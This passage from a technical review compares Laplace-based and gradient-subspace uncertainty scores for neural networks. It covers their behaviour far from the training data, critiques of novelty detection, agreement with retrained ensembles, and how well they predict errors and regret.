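| Method | Invariant to equivalent weights | Accuracy, digits | AUROC, digits against clothing | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
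|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Laplace | no | 0.146 | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.687 |
| Linearised Laplace | only for infinitely small changes | 0.926 | 0.758 | 0.863 | 0.837 |
| Laplace diffusion | yes | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.851 |

Linearised Laplace is partially invariant, in that steps in unconstrained directions leave the linearised training predictions unchanged. Equivalent networks can still have different variances, as the two-weight model shows. Diagonal and block-diagonal approximations, including the Kronecker-factored approximation that treats layers as independent, break even this partial invariance.

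Laplace diffusion had the highest AUROC of the three methods in all eight novelty-detection tests, although its margins on CIFAR-10 were small. Yet it moves only in directions that change the training predictions, so it leaves out the unconstrained directions that local ensembles rely on. This counts against the idea that detectors succeed mainly by finding predictions that the data leave undetermined. The evidence is limited because the networks had only 44,000 and 270,000 weights. Their training sets gave more equations than weights, so there may have been few completely free directions to leave out.

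### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network usually becomes fully confident as one scales up its input. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that a Gaussian distribution over the weights, even just those of the last layer, prevents this in binary classifiers. The proof uses the common approximation that divides the logit f by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance. Far from the data, multiplying the input by δ multiplies f by about δ and v by about δ², so the divided logit approaches a constant and the confidence stays below 1.

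But the limit can still be close to 1. If the logit is 3δ, the confidence approaches 99.2% when the logit's variance is δ² and 72% when it is 25δ². Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior lowers confidence, but it also does so near the training data, so it can make correct predictions look doubtful.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, adds a term to the variance that grows with the cube of the distance. The variance then outgrows the square of the logit, and the confidence falls to that of a uniform guess. The term represents infinitely many additional ReLU units, which would let the function bend anywhere. It is negligible near the data, and adding it to a trained Bayesian network doesn't change the network's average output.

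This guarantee comes from the cubic term, not from the network's gradients. If one trusts the network's straight-line extrapolation, the data may determine predictions even far from the training data. The cubic term encodes the assumption that the true function could bend there, and no measurement of the trained network can confirm or refute that assumption.

Gradient scores differ in how they behave far from the training data. As an input is scaled up, the gradient of a ReLU network's logit grows in proportion and its direction converges. The length of the residual therefore keeps increasing if the limiting direction lies partly outside the subspace. A cosine score such as GradPCA's approaches a constant, so it cannot distinguish an input scaled by 100 from one scaled by 1,000. SCOD's score for a classifier can fall because of its confidence factor.

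### The case against novelty detection as a test

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes need not learn what distinguishes them from anything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as novel inputs. Dogs and cats had overlapping features, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Uncertainty about labels can also mislead a detector. For example, ImageNet photographs that contain several objects have uncertain labels, even though they come from the training distribution.

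They make a separate argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect novel inputs. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights, so epistemic uncertainty disappears even though novel inputs still exist. To illustrate, they fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to ImageNet features for three classes (aeroplanes, dogs and trucks). As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened, approaching the performance of the ordinary network.

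The posterior does not always shrink in this way. In the three-weight model with α = 1, a million more copies of the two training inputs would leave the variance at (1, 0, 2) at about 4, because the third feature is zero in both. Young (2026) proves the same point for a more general definition of uncertainty in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Suppose that all the training inputs are 0 and their labels are random, while the label at input 1 equals a hidden bit. The bit can be learned from one observation at 1, but not from any amount of data at 0. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from uncertainty that only data at other inputs can remove.

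This weakens Li and colleagues' argument when it is applied to gradients of a whole network, where many directions may stay unconstrained. Their argument is stronger for the last layer, which has far fewer weights and whose features are likely to vary in every direction. The overlap between cats and dogs also harms last-layer scores most, since images with the same final features can have different gradients in earlier layers. But the input (30, 10, 0) is enough to show that novelty and uncertainty differ, without either argument.

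Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that a better statistical model does not always make a better detector. They modelled each ImageNet class's features as a Gaussian, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the model's fit to familiar data steadily worsened while detection improved. Zhdanov and colleagues found something similar when they dropped the curvature from a Laplace approximation.

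*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts the criticism but attributes some detection failures to faulty benchmarks. In one benchmark, the supposedly novel set contained a class from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the criticism because, even on a clean benchmark, detectors fitted only to familiar data perform worse than a classifier trained on both familiar and novel examples.

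### Agreement with retrained networks

A more direct test is to retrain the network several times and check whether the score is high where the results disagree. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, the two were correlated on small tabular datasets. Young derives when the agreement should be perfect. Take a linear model with more weights than training examples, noise-free labels and random initial weights of variance s². Gradient descent changes the weights only along the training inputs, so the remaining component keeps its random initial value. The variance of the retrained models' predictions is then

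s² ‖residual‖².

Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and trained on 20 examples. The median error was 1.9%.

This result supports residual scores as predictors of disagreement, but it weakens disagreement as evidence of epistemic uncertainty. In the three-weight model, w3 never moves during training, so the standard deviation of the predictions at (1, 0, 2) is 2s, where s is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With the same data, it is 0.2 if s is 0.1 and 2 if s is 1. If the correct prior gives every weight the same variance, the ensemble's variances are wrong by a constant factor and still rank inputs correctly. If the weights have different prior variances, the ranking can also be wrong, and ranking by the residual would be wrong in the same way. A strong weight penalty would drive w3 to zero in every model, so the models would agree while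 the residual stayed at 2.

The networks in an ensemble can also agree when uncertainty is high. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a slightly noisy version of the hidden-bit problem, using many simulated examples from both possible worlds. All the networks learned the same hedged predictions, so the uncertainty estimated from their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the correct value remained 0.368.

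Retraining on one dataset also omits the effect of which dataset was drawn. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates this effect from that of random training by training a whole ensemble on each of several resampled datasets. A residual score should match only the effect of random training, because it does not reflect the uncertainty caused by noisy labels.

### Adding relevant data

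Epistemic uncertainty should fall when one adds data relevant to the prediction, and fall much less when the added data are irrelevant. The Laplace variance behaves this way in a linear model. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the posterior also narrowed, as a Bayesian would want from a measure of uncertainty about the last layer, but the narrowing made novelty detection worse.

Young shows that familiar data can even increase uncertainty. In one simulation, two hypotheses agreed about the training region but differed outside it. As the number of familiar examples grew from 2 to 32, the uncertainty from not knowing which hypothesis was true rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 for an input outside that region. The extra data sharpened each hypothesis's prediction without showing which was right. A Laplace variance cannot rise in this way if the gradients stay fixed, because additional data can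 only increase its precision matrix.

Active learning is a different test, because a method does well at it by choosing examples that improve predictions across the whole data distribution, rather than examples whose own predictions are most uncertain. Paplhám and colleagues used images with repeated human labels to compute each candidate's true regret, and found that choosing training examples by it generally worked less well than choosing them by the entropy of the network's output. The gains that Madras and colleagues saw in active learning are therefore weak evidence that their score measures epistemic uncertainty.

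### Predicting errors on familiar inputs

A score that only detects novelty should be poor at finding errors among familiar inputs. SCOD found errors on the aircraft images, but this is ambiguous evidence, because the afternoon images were new to the network and the score may have responded partly to the time of day. Noisy labels are a further problem, because an uncertain label can produce a large loss even if the network has nothing more to learn.

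Paplhám and colleagues avoid the problem of noisy labels by measuring regret. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and they treat the distribution of these labels as the truth. They compared 14 methods, including a last-layer Laplace approximation but no gradient-subspace score. They ranked the methods by how well they identified regret and by how well they detected novel images. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 for near novel images and 0.04 for far ones. Regret rankings from two random seeds had a correlation of 0.93, so noise alone does not explain these low values. On photographs of faces labelled with apparent age, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 for near images and 0.47 for far ones.

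Predicting ordinary errors was a much better substitute for predicting regret. On CIFAR-10H, the methods ranked almost identically on the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.96, because the images with the highest expected loss also had the highest regret. But on one collection of tree images, with networks trained on the full distribution of human labels, most of the remaining loss came from ambiguous images, and the correlation fell to 0.25. Testing how well a method predicts ordinary errors can therefore provide evidence about epistemic uncertainty only if label noise does not dominate the loss.

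Regret also includes errors that no posterior over the weights can represent, such as the errors of the straight line fitted to a curve. *Position* (2025), which argues that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, examines this kind of bias with simulated data. Its tests, which include a Laplace approximation, compare the estimated noise with the true noise in regions where the model's bias is high or low. Paplhám and colleagues describe another study that retrained models on many datasets from a known simulated process. The uncertainty estimates captured only part of the variance among the trained models and none of their bias.
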